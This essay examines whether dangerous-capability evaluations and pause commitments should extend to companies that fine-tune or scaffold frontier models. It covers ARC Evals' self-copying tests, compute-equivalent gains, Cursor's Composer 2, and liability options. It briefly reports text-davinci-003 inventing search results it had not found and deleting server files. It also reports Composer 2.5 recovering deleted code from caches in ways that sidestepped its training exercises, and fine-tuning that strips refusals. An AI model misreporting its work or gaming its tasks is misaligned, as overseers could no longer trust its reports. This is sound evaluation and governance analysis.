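# Should dangerous-capability evaluations cover the companies that build on frontier models, as well as the labs that train them?

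## What the evaluations and pause commitments are, and which companies hold frontier models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make severe harm possible, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training, deploying or using a model if its test results cross a stated threshold and the required protections are missing. Both ideas took their present form in 2023. The people who developed them had in mind the upstream developers, a small group of companies that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and decide when to release them.

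Many more companies build on a model that someone else trained. Some of these downstream companies fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Some add scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Others sell or use the model unchanged. So far, laws have mainly covered upstream developers, and they usually define a frontier developer by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and has a separate category for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

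### An early test: could a model copy itself?

In early 2023 Beth Barnes and her team at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations group and the forerunner of METR, were testing language models against one threshold. The threshold was whether anyone could get a model, with fine-tuning if necessary, to copy itself to new machines, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world.

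A language model on its own only produces text, so the team wrote a small program around it. The program gave the model a goal and a few commands. One ran code on a server, another started a fresh copy of the model with a subtask as its goal, and a third let the model write out its reasoning without taking any action. The team then set tasks that a self-copying system would have to manage: improving the program's own code, writing a convincing phishing message, paying for a server and starting a new copy on it, or hiring a person to do physical work.

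One of these tasks required text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable publicly available models, to change the program so that each prompt would show how much more text the model could take in. The model divided the work sensibly and searched the right file, but the search found nothing. It then reported that it had found matches and returned an invented summary of them to the copy that had delegated the search. Across tasks, it also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running from. Barnes concluded that it had too many separate weaknesses for fine-tuning to fix.

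A single failure would have been weak evidence that the model couldn't do a task, because an evaluator who gives up early can mistake a poor setup for inability. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, took a good deal of human labour here. The testers would correct one mistake and let the model continue, to see whether it finished or ran into five new obstacles, which gave them a rough idea of how far it was from the threshold. They also had to play scam victims, since the model could not be allowed to defraud real people, and to judge whether some of the tasks had succeeded.

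All this made the test expensive and partly subjective. Barnes thought the expense reasonable because a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can spend a few per cent of that on finding out whether the result is dangerous. But a test at that price could cost a company that only adapts a model more than the adaptation itself. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports from earlier work that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training.

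The model text-davinci-003 was judged safe because it failed at the dangerous tasks, not because it refused them. Barnes expected that evaluators of later models would have to rely on refusals, and would then face the harder problem of showing that the refusals hold in every circumstance. Another company can undermine either basis for judging a model safe, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals and better tools can help a model succeed at some of the tasks it failed.

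Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes set out the wider method in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023). They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capabilities they listed included cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", which ARC Evals had already tested for in GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

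As a rule of thumb, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Safe behavior during testing therefore does not make a model count as less capable. The paper recommends that evaluators fine-tune the model and vary their prompts to expose hidden abilities, and that they test it both with and without added tools. It also recommends delaying a planned training run, or pausing one under way, if a result is sufficiently worrying.

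The method also covers changes made after release. If the developer fine-tunes the model again or connects it to new tools in a way that could raise the risk, it should evaluate the updated model before launch, and repeat the whole process if the change is large enough. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training or by the improvement on benchmarks. They designed the method for developers updating their own models. Customers can make the same changes, but the method includes no tests for them to run.

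### From a test result to a promise

An evaluation cannot by itself stop a company from ignoring the result. Barnes described two ways a developer might release a catastrophically dangerous model. It might wrongly believe the model is safe, or it might know the risk and go ahead because it expects a rival to do so anyway. Evaluations help correct the mistaken belief. To address the rivalry, she proposed that developers agree to adopt specified protections if a model reaches a set threshold, and to stop work if those protections are not in place. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can make the same commitment, because sceptics expect never to have to act on it.

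OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of such a promise. It sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons, in the text reproduced by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model is at the "High" level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from being used for harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. A model is at the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The safeguards must then be in place during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. If the safeguards are not ready, OpenAI must pause deployment at the High level, and development as well at the Critical level.

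According to METR, the first policy of this kind was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic has since narrowed that pledge. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of their own, and four more joined later.

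By METR's count, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number seems not to have changed since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study that collected every public version of these policies, also found twelve developers with one. METR's index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, found no published framework at three strong developers: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu),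 Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

Not every published policy includes a promise to stop. In METR's December tally of twelve policies, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both, and Cohere's had neither. Those figures probably overstate the companies' commitments now. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Meta's earlier policy said it would not release a model in its "high" risk class, but the newer one allows deployment once Meta has validated sufficient mitigations.

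Zhu tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies and found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently of the author, but most changes still weakened or removed commitments whichever company is left out. The commitments were not strong to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve policies and estimated that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

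Microsoft and Amazon, two of the twelve companies on the list, also run cloud services through which customers reach other developers' models, and a third, NVIDIA, supplies the computing hardware, though the list is often read as one of frontier labs. A company with a safety policy can therefore handle models that the policy does not mention. Amazon's safeguards, for example, apply when evaluations show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this wording excludes other developers' models that Amazon offers through its hosting service, Bedrock.

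### Five kinds of hold over a model

A downstream company's access to a model determines what it could usefully test or stop. The most important thing to have is the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A company without the weights may have only a connection to somebody else's server. According to Williams and colleagues, holders of the weights can usually make larger changes to the model, and the original developer is less likely to see or control what they do.

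| Kind of hold | What the holder can change | What the developer can still see or withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Prompts, tools and scaffolding, but not the weights | Requests and answers cross servers that the developer or its cloud host runs; either can filter them or close the account | Businesses that buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The model's behaviour and some of its skills, by way of the training data | The training data, the tuned model and its use; the developer can reject a job or switch the tuned model off | Fine-tuning GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface |
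| Licensed copy or training checkpoint | Possibly everything, depending on the licence and on how early the copy was saved | Whatever the contract and the place of hosting allow; a copy on the holder's own machines is hard to recall | Amazon's Nova Forge, which gives customers checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models |
| Rights through a partnership | What the agreement permits, often hosting, resale and new products | What the agreement reserves, for as long as the clause stays in it | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models |
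| Downloaded open weights | Everything, including the safeguards | Next to nothing; copies already downloaded stay where they are | Meditron, a medical model built on Meta's Llama |

A model offered through an interface can be withdrawn quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Such an order can be carried out because the model runs on servers that the developer or its hosts control. No comparable order could remove an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. When a cloud company hosts a developer's model, however, the host may hold some of the logs and some of the power to close accounts, in which case the developer depends on what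 the host passes on.

Seeing the training data is also less useful than it sounds. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions. They got past both the inspection of their training data and the automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI held the weights throughout and could have shut down the tuned model at any time if it had known there was a reason to.

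A training checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An early checkpoint may predate the stage at which the model learns to refuse dangerous requests, so a customer who has one has a different model from the finished, safeguarded product that the developer tested. Tests of the base model, which is the model after the main training run but before refusal training, would be closer to testing what the customer has, but they cannot cover skills that the customer's own data may add.

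Partnership rights are the hardest to generalise about because they depend on contracts that outsiders rarely see. Microsoft and OpenAI revised theirs in April 2026. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models but keeps a non-exclusive licence to them. OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to bring products to market. The companies also deleted the "AGI clause", which would have cut Microsoft off if OpenAI built a highly autonomous system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

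That clause was written as a commercial term, not a safety measure, but it tied a partner's access to a level of capability, which is roughly what a pause commitment between companies would have to do. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and a person familiar with the company's position told The Irish Times that Microsoft had traded exclusivity for certainty. A buyer that has built products on a model has good commercial reasons to resist any clause that could cut off its supply.

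### Modifiers and plain deployers

The table sorts companies by what they hold, but they also differ in what they do with it. Modifiers change the model or what surrounds it, by fine-tuning, further training or scaffolding, while plain deployers offer or use the model as supplied. Williams and colleagues study only modifiers, because they are asking how downstream changes add to risk. These changes can make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards, whether or not the company intends this.

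Whether a company modifies a model doesn't depend on whether it holds the weights. A start-up with only an interface account is a modifier if it builds an agent that can run code and browse the web for hours. A hosting company that downloads open weights and serves them unchanged is a plain deployer, yet it alone decides who may use that copy and whether to filter its use. The upstream evaluation may describe the host's model accurately without showing whether the safeguards the developer assumed are in place.

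The line between companies that modify models and those that only deploy them is also blurry. Williams and colleagues count prompting as a way to modify a model, along with tools and scaffolding. By that definition, almost every company that writes instructions for a chatbot is a modifier, which would include a large part of the software industry. Under the narrower definition, a company is a modifier only if it trains the model further or builds working software around it, so plain deployers remain a separate group. A deployer can then become a modifier with an afternoon of programming.

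Existing rules barely cover any of these companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a preprint that proposes graded access to powerful models, observes that company frameworks and legal compute thresholds set out what developers should do as models become more capable, but hardly address who downstream may obtain those capabilities.

One view is that the duty to run dangerous-capability evaluations, and to stop when the results require it, should extend to companies that build on frontier models, at least those whose changes to a model, or possession of its weights, can raise the risk beyond what the upstream developer tested. Another view is that the duty should stay with the upstream developer, who would have to anticipate what customers might do to the model and restrict it where necessary. Downstream companies would then receive guidance and remain liable under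 ordinary law.

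## Checking whether the original evaluation still holds after another company changes the model

Whoever is responsible for testing a model, someone has to know how long the results stay valid. A developer tests its model, finds it below a capability threshold and releases it. Another company then changes the model, so the version people use is not the one the developer tested.

The original result can stop holding in three ways. Further training can teach the model things it could not do before. Scaffolding can help it finish tasks it used to get stuck on. Either change can also weaken the safeguards, and so can simply moving the model to a new host.

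### A common measure for later improvements

Companies report improvements as points on a benchmark, which are hard to compare across benchmarks because ten extra points may be a big step on one test and a small one on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted the points into a single unit, the computing power used in training. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute would have been needed to get the same improvement without it.

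To calculate the gain from an enhancement, researchers train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C and record its score. They then add the enhancement and record the new, higher score. Next, they estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. They ran no experiments of their own. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model picked the best. This setup outscored the version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement raised the score by more than the extra training compute did.

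Where the papers offered no such pair, the estimate came from interpolation. For example, a better way of checking answers raised a maths score by 8 points. On the same test, a model trained with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point improvement matches the gain from using 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the compute.

A selection of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues shows how much the gains and the costs vary:

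| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over and reflects on its attempts | More than 10 on one coding test | None | About 80 times |
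| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reports that most of the post-training enhancements it surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent.

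Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and a customer uses another 1 per cent of that compute on an enhancement with a gain of 5. On the tasks that the enhancement helps with, the model now performs like one trained with 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. But the law counts total compute, which is only 3.03×10²⁵ FLOP, far below the threshold.

The example holds only for those tasks. A model that has learned to use a calculator is better at sums and not much else, whereas five times the training compute would have improved it more generally. Gains can also change with the size of the model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, showed a gain over an older design of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. The Transformer was a change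 to the original training rather than a later enhancement, but the result is a good reason not to apply a figure measured on small models to large ones.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Inventors tend to publish the benchmarks that make their methods look good, and some of the larger models used for comparison had been trained inefficiently, which inflates the estimated gain. For one combination of enhancements, the interpolation gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a maths test, a sign that the estimation method had failed. The estimation method also works poorly for agents, because a language model on its own can't browse the web or run code, however large it is.

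The estimates are now nearly three years old. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning, tool use and instruction-following into their models before release, so customers can't get the same gains by adding them again. New techniques still bring further gains, though. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times more training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, on three science and maths benchmarks. OpenAI made that advance itself, so it is weak evidence of what customers can add. But anyone who had evaluated GPT-4o a few months earlier would have needed to foresee a gain equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

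### Further training: Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented recent case of a downstream company adding capability is Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post of 19 March 2026 did not name another company's model as the starting point. An outside developer then found an identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in responses from Cursor's servers.

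Moonshot and Cursor have both confirmed that Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Until the identifier came to light, nobody outside the companies involved could have known which upstream evaluation applied to Composer 2, if any did.

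Cursor trained the model in two stages. It first continued the original kind of training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Cursor compared the finished model with its base:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
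|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public software projects) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The biggest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, the benchmark that favours Cursor most. Cursor wrote it and trained the model with the same tools it used in the test, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity. On SWE-bench Multilingual the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is used. The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss, because Composer 2 scores almost 11 points above even Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5.

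It also matters whether Cursor added ability or only brought out ability the model already had. An evaluator at Moonshot could have found a hidden ability by letting the original model try each task many times. If Cursor's training had only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, its average score would have risen while its best result over several attempts stayed flat. Both rose. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new routes to a solution. But Cursor measured this on its own tasks, and giving the original model more attempts might have turned up more solutions.

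Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base. That would mean Cursor spent about three times as much compute as went into the base. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 per cent, or between five and six times the base. Outsiders have not verified either share, but even if they are only roughly right, Cursor's compute relative to the base was hundreds of times the 1 per cent in the worked example. A rule written for "fine-tuning" would have to deal with both scales of modification.

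Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Its scores rose to 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual. So one upstream model, with whatever evaluation Moonshot gave it, led to two products of clearly different ability in the same year.

New behaviour also appeared during training. In some exercises, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model instead recovered a deleted piece from a leftover cache file in one case, and in another took apart compiled code to reconstruct what it needed. Cursor caught this with its own monitoring tools. Moonshot could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose in exercises that Cursor had designed. Cursor also keeps training the model on how real users respond to it and releases improved versions several times a day, so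 the results of a test that takes weeks would apply to a version that users no longer have.

Composer 2 is a large change by both measures that Shevlane and colleagues suggested, extra training and better benchmark scores. The scores show that a downstream company can add a great deal of capability. They don't show that Cursor has added a dangerous capability, because the benchmarks test skill at software engineering, which only partly overlaps with skill at attacking computer networks.

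### Scaffolding

The evidence on the effect of scaffolding is more mixed, and it is easy to read too much into the most striking comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. It published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

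Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra decide which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. When ARC Prize set the model's reasoning effort to "low", Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

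OpenAI designed the features that the second harness used, and the outsider's plain interface gave the lower score, so the comparison doesn't show what an outside company would add to a model. But an evaluator who had tested Astra only through the plain interface, for the good reason of treating all models alike, would have badly underestimated it.

METR found no such gap when it compared scaffolds for software agents. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with each scaffold. In one of METR's own scaffolds, the model simply acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another adds an adviser before each step. METR compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. Neither product outperformed the default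 scaffolds, at least for the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives scaffolds more weight. It credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the recent improvement in real-world use, and calls METR's harness almost certainly worse than either. METR's direct comparison is better evidence on how the harnesses compare, for the two models it covered. But the post could still be right about real-world use, because people use these products for work that METR's tasks don't resemble.

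The two sets of results can be reconciled. Long games reward a continuous train of thought, which the Standard harness interrupted, while METR's simple scaffolds already supplied most of what its tasks required. If that reading is correct, a downstream company's scaffolding adds a lot only when the original testers' setup lacked something important. Specialised equipment is an exception. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 project that connected a language model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. An upstream developer can test its model with a browser and a command line, but it can't easily test it with every customer's laboratory equipment.

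### Weakened safeguards

Further training can remove nearly all of a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for one of OpenAI's models.

How much another company's changes weaken the original evaluation depends on whether the developer relied on the model's inability or on its refusals. A finding of inability still holds after the refusals are removed if the developer tested a version without them, but a finding that relied on refusals does not. If the developer tested only the released version, a refusal looks the same as an inability. On one biology test in OpenAI's study, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, but a version trained to comply beat the human experts.

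Filters and account checks run outside the model, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. A company that hosts its own copy has to supply them again.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Defenders of upstream responsibility have a good answer to much of this. A developer can modify its own model as a determined outsider would, then evaluate the result. OpenAI tried this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

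Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't have built such a model from scratch. The researchers then took on that role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cyber-offence. They compared the resulting model with three leading open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which had fallen below the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

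The extra training improved the model's performance in biology. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on the other internal tests. It generally outscored the open-weight models, though only slightly on most tests. On four more tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and some 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer and using the browser better, which suggests that the training added little new knowledge of biology.

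The cyber results barely changed. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, then tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack requires many linked steps, no model succeeded without hints, including o3. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

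Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, since the model had already been trained extensively as a general agent. This strongly supports the upstream side. When the developer has already done most of the work of making a model capable, an outsider with a few million dollars may be able to add little.

An outside organization, METR (2025), reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

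However, Cursor differs from the adversary in the study. A company that spends three times the compute used to train its base model could evidently have trained a model of that size itself, which Wallace and colleagues assumed their adversary could not do. They also left out additional pre-training, the first stage of Cursor's method, which they said might have raised the scores. They did have some evidence that it would not help much in biology. The developers of gpt-oss used about half as much biological data as they had for an earlier model, o4-mini, yet the two performed about equally well on biology tests.

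OpenAI's tests have other limits, even for the adversary it had in mind. The training data were fairly small and left out some skills, including real attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were basic, and OpenAI cites earlier work in which more elaborate ones did better. A company with years of records from its own laboratories or security team might have the data that OpenAI lacked. None of these studies measured that case, so we can only guess how much such data would add.

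How far a model was below the threshold before it was modified also matters. The modified model performed about as well as o3 or worse, and o3 was itself below the threshold. The same small improvement could push a model that only just passes its evaluation over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

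### Tools that improve after the test

Even a perfect worst-case test covers only the techniques available when it is run. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained why this is difficult to fix. Her team hoped to tie each evaluation to an elicitation budget. The auditor would receive the base model and a set amount to spend on enhancing it and adding tools, and the evaluation would judge the enhanced version. But a fixed budget buys more each year if tools improve quickly. Capabilities could be very different a year later, she said, even if the labs did nothing.

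Her team had already faced a small version of this problem. It had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet but expected that somebody would soon build one, so a person stood in for the browser, clicking links and describing pages as the model instructed. Browsing plug-ins existed by the time of the interview. Evaluators can test for a future tool in this way when it is obvious what will be built next.

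For less obvious advances, Barnes wanted a lab to have to argue that its model would stay below the danger threshold even with the tools that were likely to appear. The auditors would later compare the lab's forecast with what had happened, and a lab that had underestimated progress might have to run evaluations more often. She also offered some evidence for the other side, which was that her team had not yet found ways to improve the models much on the tasks it cared about.

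Evaluators have since adopted part of this. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated aggressively six months ahead from the trend in the length of tasks models can complete, and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm. The arrival of reasoning models was probably such a break.

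Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protections take effect before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvement. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in one attempt out of ten. They argued that the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored what customers did through its interface and stopped risky enhancements. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor use this way, so the buffer has to cover all later improvement.

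### Which changes the original result covers

The upstream side is right about modest changes made soon after release. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples, or connects it to ordinary tools, is unlikely to get more dangerous capability out of it than the developer did, provided the developer tested it without refusals, with good scaffolding and with further training aimed at the danger in question. The OpenAI study is the best evidence for this, but its support is limited because it covers one model in two fields and few developers have published anything as thorough. If the developer tested only the finished product through a plain interface, even a modest change can make the result wrong.

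The case for a new evaluation is much stronger when a company trains on the scale of Composer 2. The base model's developer cannot reproduce an effort several times larger than its own, and would have no reason to try for each customer. The same is probably true when companies add specialist data or laboratory equipment in a dangerous field, even if they use little compute. That argument is based on what the upstream tests leave out, not on measured gains.

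Better tools make every copy of a model more capable over time, including copies that nobody has modified. The model therefore needs a new evaluation as time passes, whether or not a downstream company has changed it. It makes little sense for hundreds of companies with the same model to run that evaluation separately.

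## Choosing who should evaluate: the developer, the downstream company, or both

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues described three ways a government could deal with the risk that modifiers add. It could regulate the modifiers. It could hold upstream developers responsible for what customers are likely to do to their models. Or it could pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and on tort law, which lets people sue when someone's carelessness harms them. A government could also combine these. The paper focuses on the EU and the UK and assumes that governments will regulate upstream developers in any case.

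### What each option would require

Regulating modifiers would involve many of the same tasks as regulating developers, but different companies would do them. Some of the duties that Williams and colleagues list refer to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Task | Duty on the modifier | Duty on the upstream developer |
|---|---|---|
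| Testing | Show that the modified model is still safe, for instance because it stays within the developer's original safety case | Test whether likely modifications could raise the risk, and guard against those that could |
| Safeguards | Replace any safeguards that the modification weakened | Limit what customers may change, for instance by blocking or checking fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute |
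| Oversight | Register with the authority and report incidents | Vet customers, monitor what they do through the interface and cut off those who break the rules |
| Information | Update the model's documentation | Tell customers what the model can do and which changes are unsafe |

A duty on modifiers lets the regulator act directly against the company that made a dangerous change. That company knows its own training data, tools and customers, but it may know little about the underlying model and can weaken its safety training without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened the safety training of several models, including some that customers could access only through an interface. A company that doesn't know its model has stopped refusing dangerous requests won't think to add other safeguards in place of the refusals.

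An upstream developer usually has more money, more specialists and a better understanding of its model than a downstream company. Many developers already say they monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and test their models with agent scaffolding, so a law requiring these measures would partly just make the rest do the same. But a developer's control depends on how it releases the model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, where most developers share open models. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 21.2 per cent had a policy on acceptable use. Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4 per cent. These licences grant such broad rights that a separate use policy may have no legal force.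 Even when a policy is enforceable, the developer often can't see what people do with their copies of the model. So a duty to forbid dangerous modifications would achieve little for most open-weight models. Their developers can still do worst-case testing before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Upstream duties could also make developers too cautious. A developer that is held responsible for its customers may forbid harmless modifications along with dangerous ones, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it monitored them. And if a modifier evades the developer's controls, the regulator has no direct power over the modifier.

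Tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others, so it doesn't depend on a list of specific duties and can cover harms that no regulator foresaw. Contracts complicate liability, because an indemnity clause in a developer's terms may make either the customer or the developer bear the cost of a claim against the other. Proof is a larger difficulty, because a victim would have to show that a particular company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, while the company holds most of the evidence.

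The EU has made some claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In the United States, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* is testing how far existing law applies when a company's models and agents break it. Even where liability applies, though, no company could pay for harms on the scale that dangerous-capability evaluations are about, such as tens of thousands of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than that scale would justify.

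*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which is voluntary guidance, assigns each task to whichever company has enough information, capability or opportunity to do it, or has substantially more of these than others in the chain. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but two companies could each conclude in good faith that the other is better placed to do a task.

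No company sees the whole supply chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer supplies the model and the computing infrastructure, while the customer supplies the data and the expertise in its field. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon," from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how little companies can see beyond the partners they have contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a rule placing the full burden on one company would make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. That is a good argument for dividing the duties, but it doesn't settle who should run the evaluation.

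### The case for covering every holder of a frontier base model

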